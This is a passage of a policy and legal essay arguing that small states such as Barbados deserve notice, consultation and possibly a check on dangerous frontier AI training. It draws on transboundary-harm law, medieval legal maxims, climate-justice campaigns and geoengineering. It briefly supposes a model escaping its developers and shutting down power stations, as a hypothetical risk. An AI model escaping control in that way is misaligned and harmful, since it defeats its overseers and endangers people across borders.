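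Several groups want to do something similar for AI. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* announced a coalition with a Stanford laboratory in 2025, arguing that everyone affected by AI should be included in the debate. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* offers five designs, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, 2026) asks the UN to create "docking points" where official talks would have to consider what such assemblies conclude. The campaign behind this proposal, Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026.

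Landemore and Tang go further and propose an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers the stag, but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Likewise, they think the United States and China would each prefer a shared slowdown if each could trust the other to keep to it. Such trust requires a way to check what companies are doing and a witness whom every side believes.

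Independence is an advantage here, because neither government will readily trust the other's officials. But choosing people by lot would nearly always leave out a state as small as Barbados. Of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population, about 170 would come from a state of 1.4 billion and about 41 from a state of 340 million. Barbados, with 280,000 people, would have a member in roughly one assembly out of 29. Reserving seats for small countries would fix that, but would somewhat weaken the equal treatment of individuals that made the lottery attractive.

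Members of such an assembly also couldn't make binding decisions or enforce rules, and voters couldn't remove them. The assembly could therefore tell governments things they don't want to hear, but it couldn't take the place of governments.

### A claim held in trust

Mottley's argument starts from a danger to people, and the collapse of a state is terrible because of what its people lose. On this argument, a state holds its claim to a voice on behalf of its people, although international law also gives states a standing of their own. Barbados, for example, may speak in the General Assembly whatever its citizens think. If states held this claim to a voice in their own right, a government could promise to keep quiet about a dangerous training programme in exchange for a data centre, and its people would have no special ground for complaint.

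A state therefore holds this claim in trust, much as a guardian acts for a child. The Roman maxim about "what touches all" originally concerned guardianship. Similarly, Van Rooyen argues in a doctoral thesis that a state's consent can't properly legitimate international law unless its people have authorised it, and Besson holds that democratic consent must be free, fair and informed, and must respect political equality.

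A government that speaks in trust for its people should find out what they think about the danger, tell them what it plans to say, and report the answer it gets. Barbados could hold a parliamentary debate before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and could ask a panel of randomly chosen residents to question the ministers. The government could still bargain. It might reasonably accept some additional risk in return for better medicines if the medicines reached the people who bore the risk, but it couldn't defend a deal that benefited only ministers and their friends.

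The trust also limits a government's freedom to refuse cooperation. Christiano thinks states may not decline to join treaties that pursue aims everyone must share, such as avoiding environmental catastrophe, unless they can give an explanation that falls within reasonable disagreement. A state could argue, for example, that the treaty won't work and an alternative would be better, or that its burdens are crushing or severely unfair. Wanting to benefit from other countries' efforts is not enough. His list of aims doesn't mention AI, but preventing an AI catastrophe seems to belong on it for the same reasons.

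This standard also applies to developer states. The United States could refuse a limit on training because it expected China to cheat, if it also suggested a way to verify compliance. The American science adviser's warning about a "drift toward global governance" would not be an adequate reason by itself, because it doesn't address whether the limit would make people safer.

When a government fails as a trustee, its people keep their claim to a voice. Other countries can't take a dictator's silence as his subjects' agreement, and they have good reason to hear exiles, minorities and citizens' panels directly. A developer state can't use a government's poor representation of its people as a reason to ignore them, and would have to find a better way to hear them.

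## Being heard, voting and vetoing: how much influence the claim supports

Suppose a company in California plans to train a model more capable than any before it. Barbados could get a letter about the plan, a chance to object and a written reply to its objections. It could get a vote on whether the training goes ahead, or a veto over it. Or it could get only the right to complain and claim compensation afterwards. Under premise 4 of Mottley's argument, Barbadians are due a voice, which covers the letter, the chance to object and the reply.

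A hearing, advance notice and a written reply are each worth less without the others. The Global Dialogue offers only a hearing, which does little for a government that doesn't know what the company is planning. Even a veto is useless to a government that learns about the training a month later. A written reply matters because other people can check the reasons in it.

The all-affected principle doesn't specify whether those affected should be heard, have a vote or hold a veto. Lawyers have argued about this for about fifteen centuries, first in disputes over guardianship and taxes, and later in disputes over rivers and smoke.

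### From everyone's consent to a summons

Melissa Lane (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change*, traces the maxim about "what touches all" to a law that the emperor Justinian made in 531 about several guardians who shared responsibility for one ward. Nobody could end the joint guardianship by legal proceedings unless all the guardians consented, because what touched them all in the same way needed the approval of them all. Each guardian therefore had a veto. Roman law gave people who drew water from the same aqueduct only a right to be heard on certain decisions about how it was run.

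In the Middle Ages the maxim spread into church law and politics. English kings, for instance, accepted that everyone must consent to extraordinary taxes for the defence of the realm. But as lawyers applied it to larger groups, it became easier to abuse. A party could delay a case indefinitely by ignoring a summons, or by insisting that the court also summon other people who might be affected, some of whom were overseas or in the Holy Land.

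Henry de Bracton, a thirteenth-century English jurist, used a weaker version. He left out the words "in the same way", so people could count as touched even if a decision affected them in different ways. He also required only that the court summon everyone concerned, not that they all approve. Someone who had the chance to speak and stayed away could no longer stop the case.

Lane draws a similar lesson for climate change. In her view, those who decide should have to consider everyone affected, and some people may speak for others who can't, but nobody gets a veto. At the end of her chapter, however, she writes that governments have failed so gravely on climate change that the lack of a veto is "of increasing concern", though she offers no solution. She quotes a Pakistani senator on the floods of 2022, which devastated a country that produces less than 1% of global emissions.

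Medieval lawyers gave up the veto because a court that never reaches a decision leaves a wronged person without justice. That reason is weaker when the decision is whether to start something dangerous, because the danger doesn't begin until somebody decides to go ahead. Medieval practice can't settle what anyone owes a state such as Barbados.

Lane also points out that the maxim depended on rights people already had. A guardian could demand a hearing because someone had already appointed him. For states, the closest equivalent to such a right is the right not to suffer serious harm from activities in another country.

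### Smoke, water and pulp mills

In the 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and caused damage there. The tribunal in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country. It held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, and it imposed controls on the fumes to prevent further damage. The same reasoning would make the United States answerable for harm that an American AI company does abroad.

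The tribunal limited the rule to serious cases with clear and convincing evidence of injury. Nobody can supply such evidence of an AI catastrophe before it happens. The tribunal also discussed a Swiss dispute over a shooting range that endangered a neighbouring canton. The Swiss court had let the shooting resume after improvements, although some danger remained, because a canton need not take more precautions near its border than it takes inland. For AI, that standard would entitle Barbadians to the same protection Americans have. That protection would do little for them if Americans accepted a high risk because they expected most of the benefit.

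France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity and then return the same amount to the river that carried it into Spain. Spain insisted that France needed Spanish consent first. In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the Arbitral Tribunal rejected this claim because a "right of veto" would let one state paralyse another's power over its own territory.

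But the arbitrators didn't leave France free to ignore Spain. They held that France had to give notice even though it was sure its plan would do Spain no harm, because a state that may suffer the effects is "the sole judge of its interests". France also had to consult in good faith and accommodate Spain as far as its own interests allowed. A state would break these duties if it dragged out the talks or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals. France had met them, so it won. An *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* about the lake was nevertheless in force by 1970.

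*Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out general rules for lawful activities that could cause significant harm abroad. The rules expressly include activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". States at risk get notice, information and consultation. If the talks fail, the state where the activity takes place may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. According to the commentary, any other rule would in effect give the states at risk a veto.

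The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them as of July 2015. But parts of them restate customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion that one of these parts, the duty to prevent significant environmental harm, is customary law.

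The same court had already shown that timing matters. Uruguay let two companies plan pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, under a treaty that required notice through a joint commission. It gave one mill its first environmental permit in February 2005 but did not send Argentina the file until between August 2005 and January 2006. The International Court of Justice (2010) ruled that Uruguay should have given notice before it issued the permit. It also ruled that Uruguay could not authorise or carry out construction while the two countries were negotiating, since the talks would then have had no purpose. The judges counted the foundations as part of the mill, rejecting Uruguay's argument that they were only preparatory work.

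The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to cooperate but not its duties to protect the environment, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina still got no veto over the mill. The judges quoted an older ruling that a duty to negotiate "does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", and held that Uruguay was free to build once the talks had failed. The court treated its finding against Uruguay as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed open. A government that expects only a rebuke may choose to give notice late.

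### Who would have to tell whom about a training run

No government has agreed to apply the 2001 articles to AI. If the United States did so for the Californian company's model, the procedure would look roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | United States | Requires the company to apply for authorisation | Before training, and before any major change |
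| Assessment | United States | Makes sure someone assesses the possible harm abroad | Before it decides on the application |
| Notice | United States, to every state at risk | Sends the assessment and the technical information behind it | Before it decides |
| Response | Barbados | Informs its own public, then replies | Within six months |
| Consultation | Both, if either asks | Look for safeguards that both can accept | Within a period they agree at the start |
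| Decision | United States | Takes Barbados's interests into account, even without agreement | After the talks |
| Monitoring | Both | Exchange information relevant to safety | For as long as the risk lasts |

The United States has not taken the first step, on which all the later ones depend. It doesn't license training runs, so foreign governments have no decision to comment on. The articles would also give foreign governments up to six months before training began, far more time than the US government now asks companies to give it before a release.

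Requiring six months' notice for every run would be very slow in an industry that releases new models all the time. It would be more workable to give notice of a whole programme, with limits on the computing power it may use and the outside systems its models may reach. The company would need new permission, and other states would need new notice, only if the programme were to go beyond those limits.

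Companies also can't be certain what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so the first notice could contain only a forecast. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state must pass on relevant data that becomes available later, and an activity that once looked safe can be covered when new knowledge reveals a danger. If tests halfway through training showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the United States would have to tell the other states then. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, the United States would have to give notice before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

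The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) require that, in an emergency, the state notify those at risk "without delay and by the most expeditious means". OpenAI reported the Australian breach about four weeks after recording it. Under the articles, the American government would have had to warn the Australian government, and it could do so only if it required companies to report such incidents promptly.

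If the United States sent no notice, Barbados could ask for one. It would need documented grounds, which the International Law Commission says must amount to more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". Companies' own reports on their models might supply some, though a small state would need experts to read them. If the United States still saw no reason to give notice, Barbados could insist on consultations and ask it to reduce the risk while they lasted. Barbados could also ask for a pause in the training, and where appropriate the United States would have to grant one for a reasonable period. This right would give Barbados much more influence than a hearing in Geneva.

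Secrecy is one of two ways the developer state could avoid much of this. It may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, although it must still share as much as it can. This exception would justify keeping the weights and training methods private. It would less easily justify hiding safety test results or the emergency plan, but a government that sees AI as the key to military power will probably try to hide those too.

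The other limit is that the articles cover only harm resulting from an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission's commentary gives the example of a weapons store, which is covered because it might explode by accident, not because its owner might start a war. A terrorist's use of a model to design a disease would be more like starting the war, because a human choice would come between the training and the deaths. A model that escaped its developers and shut down power stations would be more like the accidental explosion, although it would cross the border as data rather than as smoke or shrapnel.

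The Commission adopted the restriction mainly to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, so there is a fair argument for including escapes. The argument for including misuse is weaker, because the Arbitral Tribunal in the Lake Lanoux case noted that states don't need their neighbours' permission to possess powerful technologies, even if they could use them for harm.

### A duty to regulate that may already exist

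In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing measures to prevent harm that may be serious or irreversible. States developed the principle mainly for environmental dangers, but the three legal scholars think it has become a general principle of international law that covers any threat to humanity's existence. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to actively protect people as well as not to kill them. If both parts of this argument are correct, a government can't wait for proof that AI is dangerous before regulating it.

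Both parts are open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether it had become general international law, and the United States argued in that case that it was an "approach" rather than a principle. Barbados would face a different problem in relying on the right to life, because human rights treaties mostly oblige a state to protect people in its territory or under its jurisdiction. The United States has long denied that its main treaty obligations extend to people abroad.

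A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. The International Law Commission says that the care a state must take increases with the hazard, and that a state may have to act before there is full scientific certainty if the damage could be serious or irreversible. A government that lets companies train increasingly capable systems without checking the danger to other countries would struggle to show that it had taken due care. It could reply that voluntary testing is enough, and no court has ruled on whether it is.

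Even if Druzin and colleagues are right that there is a duty to regulate, that duty doesn't by itself give anyone abroad a say. The United States could write strict rules without consulting anyone outside the country. But if those rules required a permit for dangerous training, other states would have a decision to comment on.

### When nobody can repair the harm

The rulings against a veto all concerned harm that was limited, or that someone could stop or pay for later. France was going to return all of Spain's water, and the arbitrators remarked that nobody had clearly alleged an abnormal risk. The pulp mills might have polluted a river, but Argentina could have gone back to court. The 2001 articles likewise preserve the rights of affected states when a project goes ahead over their objections. A state that loses the argument can therefore still seek a remedy if it turns out to be right.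 After a large enough AI catastrophe, no remedy would be available, so a procedure that was fair for a pulp mill may not be fair for a training run that could kill everyone.

The old maxim also supports a stronger claim in this case. Justinian's law required all the guardians to approve a decision that would end the guardianship and affect them all in the same way. Bracton's weaker rule suits decisions that affect people differently, as most do. Human extinction would affect everyone in the same way and end everything that people hold in common, so the maxim, read literally, would require everyone's approval.

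American law also supports this to some extent. The tribunal in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* relied on a case in which Georgia sued copper companies in Tennessee over sulphur fumes. The US Supreme Court said that Georgia had "the last word" on whether its mountains would lose their forests, and that it could demand an end to the pollution instead of taking money. A state that can refuse money for its forests can presumably also refuse it for the lives of its people.

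The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in how far they can be corrected. If other countries wrongly stop a safe training run for a year, people lose a year of its benefits and some may die as a result, but the company can still train the model the following year. If the United States wrongly permits a run that ends in human extinction, nobody will be left to correct the decision.

These are strong reasons for letting someone other than the developer stop a dangerous training run, but they don't show that each state should be able to do it alone. Suppose a proposal is safe and valuable, and each of the UN's 193 members independently has a 1% chance of rejecting it anyway, through error, spite or hope of a bribe. The chance that nobody rejects it is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. Under a consensus rule, the same governments could just as easily block a treaty to make training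 safer. That would leave people exposed to the danger, whereas a veto over a dangerous act at least keeps their options open. Even Georgia didn't get everything it asked for, because the court's eventual order against one of the companies only reduced the likely damage.

A vote could provide a check without giving every state a veto. Governments could vote on how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company must provide, and let independent inspectors apply those rules. Having nearly 200 governments vote on each training run would make little sense, since few could judge the technical evidence. If raising the limit on acceptable risk took a two-thirds majority, no state could block an increase alone, but just over a third of them could block it together. States would still have to decide whether each gets one vote or votes are weighted by population, and the developer states would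 have to agree to be bound by the result.

A single state could still have the power to start a review. Under the articles in the Centre for International Law text, if two states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can call for a fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a neutral chair. The commission's findings aren't binding, but both states must consider them in good faith. For a risk of irreversible catastrophe, the commission would have to start work at once, and the training would have to wait until the commission had reported and the developer state had responded. Barbados would need solid grounds to trigger such a review, and if the inspectors found the training safe enough under the agreed rules, the training would go ahead over Barbados's objection.

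## Climate justice as a precedent

Barbados has helped to press a similar claim about the climate before. In May 2026, Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, brought a climate resolution to the UN General Assembly on behalf of a dozen states, including Barbados (Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Vanuatu's ambassador told the Assembly that the people who bear the heaviest burden are "very often those who contributed least to the problem" (Arab News, *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*, 2026). Small states have argued this way since about 1990, long enough to judge what they have gained from being heard.

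### Lane's two grounds

Melissa Lane gives two moral grounds for the climate claim in *The All-Affected Principle and Climate Change*. One treats the atmosphere as a commons. The atmosphere can hold only so much added carbon before warming passes a tolerable level, and nobody owned that capacity beforehand, so each person has a moral right to a fair share of it. Lane uses an estimate that the world could emit 820 billion tonnes of carbon in total and had emitted just over 400 billion by 2010. Fossil fuels have since added about 10 billion tonnes a year, so the world has now emitted about two-thirds of the total.

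Countries' shares of past emissions are very unequal. By Lane's figures, the United States produced 26% of emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 1870 and 2015, the European Union (which then included Britain) 23%, China 13%, Russia 7%, Japan 4% and India 3%. Adding rough estimates for the ten years to 2025 gives about 24% for the United States, 20% for the same European countries and 16% for China. China has narrowed the gap, but Reuters' *UN backs world court climate opinion; U.S. among few to oppose* (2026) still describes the United States as the biggest historical emitter. Americans never made up much more than 6% of the world's population in that period, so they have emitted around four times an equal share or more. The billion people in the poorest countries produced less than 1% of the world's emissions in 2011.

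The other ground is a right not to suffer unjust harm, or an unjust risk of it. Someone who drives well above the speed limit wrongs the people he endangers, even if he hits nobody. Lane discusses a proposal by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon that emitters could pay now for the risks they impose on people far in the future, just as speeding drivers could all pay into a fund for the people some of them will injure. Lane allows that emissions people need for a decent standard of living may not be wrongful.

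The right against imposed risk applies to frontier AI almost unchanged, but the carbon budget does not. A similar budget for risk might cap the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 in 1,000 and give everyone an equal share, so that a company planning a dangerous training run would have to buy shares from people elsewhere, including Barbadians. However, nobody can measure the risk a particular run adds the way they can count tonnes of carbon. A poor country can also reasonably ask to emit more while its people still lack electricity, because each extra power station does only a little damage. The same argument would be very weak for a dangerous training run, since a single one might use up the whole risk budget.

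### The island states and 1.5 °C

The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, is best known for seeking to limit warming to 1.5 °C. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, most large governments treated 2 °C as the limit. The island states, whose slogan was "1.5 to stay alive", got only a promise to review the figure. By the end of that review in 2015, the scientists involved had reported that 2 °C was not a safe limit. In Paris that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, gathered a coalition that the European Union and eventually the United States joined. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

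The political scientist Carola Betzold, who studied the island states' diplomacy in the 1990s, described their method as borrowing power. They couldn't threaten anyone, so they relied on scientists, on lawyers and campaigners from richer countries, and on the embarrassment other governments would feel at refusing people who might lose their homes. Studies of small-state influence often compare what a delegation asked for with what the final text contains, which is a fair test of influence over the text but weaker evidence of what caused it. The European Union and the United States had their own reasons to join de Brum's coalition, and nobody can say how much of the result the islands would have won without them.

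They also had to make a concession in return. The United States insisted that the decision adopting the Paris Agreement specify that the Agreement's article on loss and damage, meaning the harm that climate change does despite efforts to prevent it or adapt to it, gave no basis for liability or compensation.

In 2023, governments completed their first official review of progress and found that emissions were not on track to meet the 1.5 °C goal. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. Governments' plans are more ambitious than they were in 2015, though the falling price of solar panels and batteries probably explains much of that. Governments still disagree about fossil fuels. In November 2026, the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a summit text that lacked clear references to curbing them, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31*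 (2026).

### The loss-and-damage fund

In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of the island states, that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool against rising seas. Governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage in 2022 and set it up the following year. The fund approved its first payout in October 2026, 35 years after Vanuatu's proposal.

The money was for Nepal, where an avalanche of rock and ice in August had caused floods that killed more than 1,400 people. The government asked for $20 million, the most the fund allows for a single project, and the fund's board provisionally set it aside at an emergency meeting. Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares the request with an official estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and losses. A senior Nepali official quoted in ABC News' *UN climate fund promises just $20 million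 for Nepal flood recovery* (2026) called the sum "a very small amount compared to what we lost", but also thought it showed that the world could make the right decision in time to help.

The fund can't afford many such decisions. Countries have pledged about $822 million, and developing countries have submitted 176 requests for a total of $2.8 billion. Countries have also been slow to pay their pledges. Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead* put the money available for the first projects at only $250 million, and Third World Network reports that board members complained that countries were still behind on paying pledges made in 2023. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that the start-up phase could use up most of the money, since the first formal round of new contributions won't begin before 2027.

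At the November 2026 summit, the poorest countries asked for a text calling on developed countries to make substantial new contributions, but they didn't get it. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the final version dropped even a weaker sentence recognising the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

### Vanuatu goes to court

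Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes another campaign, which law students in the Pacific began in 2019. They wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on what states owe one another over the climate. Vanuatu took up the idea, and in 2023 the General Assembly unanimously asked the court for an advisory opinion. Such opinions are not binding, but 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings, including some states that had never appeared before the court.

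The judges gave a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, described in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). They held that the duty to prevent significant harm applies whenever there is a risk of such harm, even if none has happened yet. How much care a state must take depends on the probability and severity of the harm together. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies, and it can't excuse itself on the grounds that many others contributed. Each state owes the duty to all others, so a country can complain of a breach without having suffered damage. To get reparation, however, it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's wrongful conduct and its own losses.

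The court also gave the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C goal more legal force. Because governments had repeated the goal in later decisions, the judges treated it as the agreement's main one. National climate plans, taken together, must be capable of meeting it. Within ten years, a phrase about "efforts" had become a legal standard, which is the best evidence from the climate talks that a gain in wording can matter later. Russia rejected this standard, telling the General Assembly that 1.5 °C was "in no way a legally binding threshold", according to Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg (2026), who campaigned for the court's opinion.

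Judge Georg Nolte voted for the opinion but worried that it might raise "false hopes" that lawsuits could make up for missing climate finance. He also thought governments might avoid new treaties if courts could later read unexpected duties into them. Governments might avoid AI treaties for the same reason.

In May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the eight. The American government had urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, but Vanuatu went ahead with it. To win votes, the sponsors dropped a plan for an international register of damage, which would have recorded evidence and claims. The resolution is not binding. The secretary-general will report in 2027 and another debate will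 follow in 2028, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

| Campaign | Gain in text or law | Gain in emissions or money |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | A goal in the Paris Agreement, which the court later treated as the main one | Better national plans, but emissions higher than in 2015 |
| Loss and damage | A UN fund with its own board | About $822 million pledged, and $20 million set aside for the first recipient |
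| Advisory opinion | A duty to prevent harm, including harm by private companies | Nothing yet that anyone can trace to it |

Small states have had more success in shaping the wording of climate agreements than in securing emissions cuts or money. That wording still mattered, because without the 1.5 °C goal the court would have had a much weaker standard to apply. The larger worry for AI is pace, since ten years passed between the Paris Agreement and the court's opinion, while AI companies release more capable models several times a year. If small states win only good wording on AI, and a court needs a decade to give it force, the dangerous decisions may already have been made.

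### How well the comparison fits

Billions of people cause climate change, and almost all of them also suffer from it. Lane compares it to racism and other structural injustices, in which nobody can trace one person's loss to another person's act. So few companies develop frontier AI that investigators could probably identify the one behind a disaster, if any investigators survived. The court allowed small states to complain about climate change even though each emitter's share of the harm is hard to determine, so on this point Barbados has a stronger case over AI.

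Having few developers would also make a remedy simpler, because two governments could limit most of the dangerous training, whereas nearly every government has to cut emissions. But having few developers also leaves small states with fewer useful allies. The Marshall Islands could recruit the EU, a large emitter whose own cuts mattered, while no third power in frontier AI has influence close to that of the United States or China.

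The evidence is much better for climate risk than for AI catastrophe. Everyone in the court case accepted the reports of the UN's climate panel as the best available science, and the judges considered the risk "indisputably established". After the Nepal floods, researchers found that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that helped hold the mountainside together. Nobody can produce findings like these about AI. The court's version of precaution requires "reliable scientific evidence" of a risk, and a developer state would deny that forecasters' estimates qualify.

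However, the climate claim also began before the harm had been measured. When the island states organised in 1990, scientists could show that the world had warmed slightly, but the argument was mostly about the future. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, largely because of forecasts. Most experts accepted the physics behind those forecasts, but forecasts about AI have no such foundation. So the precedent supports acting before harm arrives, but it isn't a guide to what to do when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

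Responsibility for past harm plays a large part in climate disputes but almost none in disputes over catastrophic AI risk. Old emissions are still warming the planet, so vulnerable countries can ask others to repair the damage as well as cut emissions. Governments have spent years arguing over who should pay for earlier generations' emissions and whether China, now the largest emitter, still counts as a developing country. AI companies haven't caused a catastrophe, so they owe nobody repair for one. A country such as Barbados can ask them only to take care and give it a say in future decisions, which avoids a dispute over historical responsibility.

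Some climate losses can't be compensated either. Tuvalu is on average 2 metres above sea level, and much of it will probably be under water at high tide by 2100. More than a third of its people have applied for a climate visa to Australia. The court said that a state doesn't necessarily cease to exist when it loses its territory, but that does little for people who have to leave. Still, people from Tuvalu will be alive to receive whatever they are owed, and there will be governments to pay it.

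McKinnon's idea of paying for risk in advance suits AI better than a fund that pays after a disaster. Governments could charge companies for dangerous AI training and immediately spend the money on computer security teams, hospital beds and food stocks in exposed countries. This could save many lives in a lesser catastrophe, though it would do nothing against extinction. The loss-and-damage fund suggests that the charge should be compulsory, because money can be slow to reach a fund that relies on voluntary pledges.

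Poorer states want a share of the benefits in both climate and AI policy. This can conflict with their interest in safety, as it did in the debate over Vanuatu's resolution. Algeria, on behalf of a group made up mostly of Gulf and fossil-fuel-producing states, proposed adding a passage on climate finance. Egypt, Pakistan and India seemed sincere in arguing for more finance. The island states stood to gain the most from it, but they opposed the amendment because it would have reopened the Paris bargain. The Assembly voted on it together with an amendment on fossil fuels and 1.5 °C, and rejected both by 91 votes to 53. Shetye and colleagues were not neutral, but they seem right that the change would have invited others to weaken the text. Governments that want fewer limits on AI could use the demand for capacity-building to weaken an agreement in the same way.

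A solar farm paid for with climate finance supplies power and also limits climate change by replacing coal. A data centre in Bridgetown, by contrast, would do little to make a training run in California safer, except perhaps by helping Barbadians to test models for themselves. A developer state that pays for the data centre has therefore met the demand for a share of the benefits but not the demand for protection.

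### Solar geoengineering

Climate change is a poor parallel for frontier AI in one respect, because no single country could have caused it. Solar geoengineering is a better parallel. It means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by spreading sulphur high in the atmosphere, and one rich state could probably do it alone. Fung and Gray open their book with the novel *Termination Shock*, in which a rich man does it by himself.

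In Fung and Gray's variation on the story, the United States is well governed, its people expect to gain from the cooling, and they fully support the billionaire. A farmer abroad whose rains failed would still have no say. Likewise, if American voters decided after an excellent debate that faster growth was worth a small chance of an AI catastrophe, the fisherman in Barbados would have had no say in the decision.

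Something similar happened on a tiny scale in 2022, when an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons from Mexico containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide without asking the government. The release was harmless. Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company carried on in Nevada. Mexico could prevent launches from its own territory, but enough launches from Nevada would still change its weather. Mottley's "kill switch" for AI models would likewise not protect a country from the effects of models run elsewhere.

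As with AI, the harm from large-scale geoengineering lies in the future, experts disagree about it, and some of the people at risk might welcome the technology. An island state that expects to lose its land to the sea could well prefer the risks of cooling the planet with sulphur. Geoengineering is easier to detect and reverse than AI, though. Satellites would spot a layer of sulphur, but a training run is harder to see because it takes place inside a building. The sulphur would also fall out of the air within a year or two, so other countries could hope to stop the project, although a sudden stop after decades of cooling would bring very rapid warming. They might not have that long to respond to an AI system that had escaped its developers.

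Governments have made little progress on rules for geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, which the United States has never joined, made a non-binding request that states refrain from large-scale geoengineering. Switzerland proposed in 2019 and again in 2024 that the UN Environment Assembly take up the subject, but couldn't get agreement either time. At the next session, in Nairobi in December 2025, nobody submitted a draft on it. Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, report that delegates and campaigners discussed geoengineering in hallways and at side events, although it wasn't on the formal agenda. The Assembly will not meet again until December 2027, according to MyJoyOnline.

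Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting in Iceland where researchers, advocates and funders discussed deliberate intervention in the climate. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants states to renounce them, and researchers featured in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) conclude that international law already points toward non-use.

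Outsiders have gained much less say over geoengineering than over carbon emissions, even though geoengineering more obviously gives one actor power over everyone else. Their moral claim is at least as strong, so the difference is probably due to institutions. On emissions, small states had a nearly universal treaty, annual meetings, a scientific panel that governments accepted, and eventually a court. AI has a new panel and a forum whose mandate expires in 2027.

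Barbados could also seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on what developer states owe to the people their AI companies endanger. The General Assembly can request an opinion on any legal question by a vote in which no state has a veto. The judges would have far less to work with than they had on the climate, where governments had been making treaties for more than thirty years. They might say only that states must take care and consult one another. Even that would give small states something to cite when a developer state calls its safety rules a purely domestic matter. Barbados would have to start soon, since Vanuatu's opinion came six years after the students had the idea.

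## The objection that voice without capability is symbolic

Suppose the United States gave Barbados a full voice on a dangerous training run, with notice, a chance to object and a written reply. A sceptical diplomat could still call this symbolic. Barbados has no laboratory that could check the company's safety tests, no power to stop the training, and little it could offer or withhold to secure more caution. The American official drafting the reply knows this, so nothing prevents her from claiming to have considered Barbados's concerns when she hasn't.

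The hearing might do harm. Afterwards, the developer state can claim that it consulted everybody, and governments that took part will find it harder to complain. A small foreign ministry also has few people to spare. If its only technology specialist spends a month on a submission that nobody in Washington reads, she can't spend that month negotiating what her country's hospitals pay for AI.

### What the United States and China offer other states

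On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister urged governments to write common rules through the UN, according to a Xinhua report by Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He also warned against a drift toward global governance. In the official American text, linked by the Center on International Cooperation, that warning covers dialogue "in this forum and in others", which presumably includes the Global Dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he added on social media that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control".

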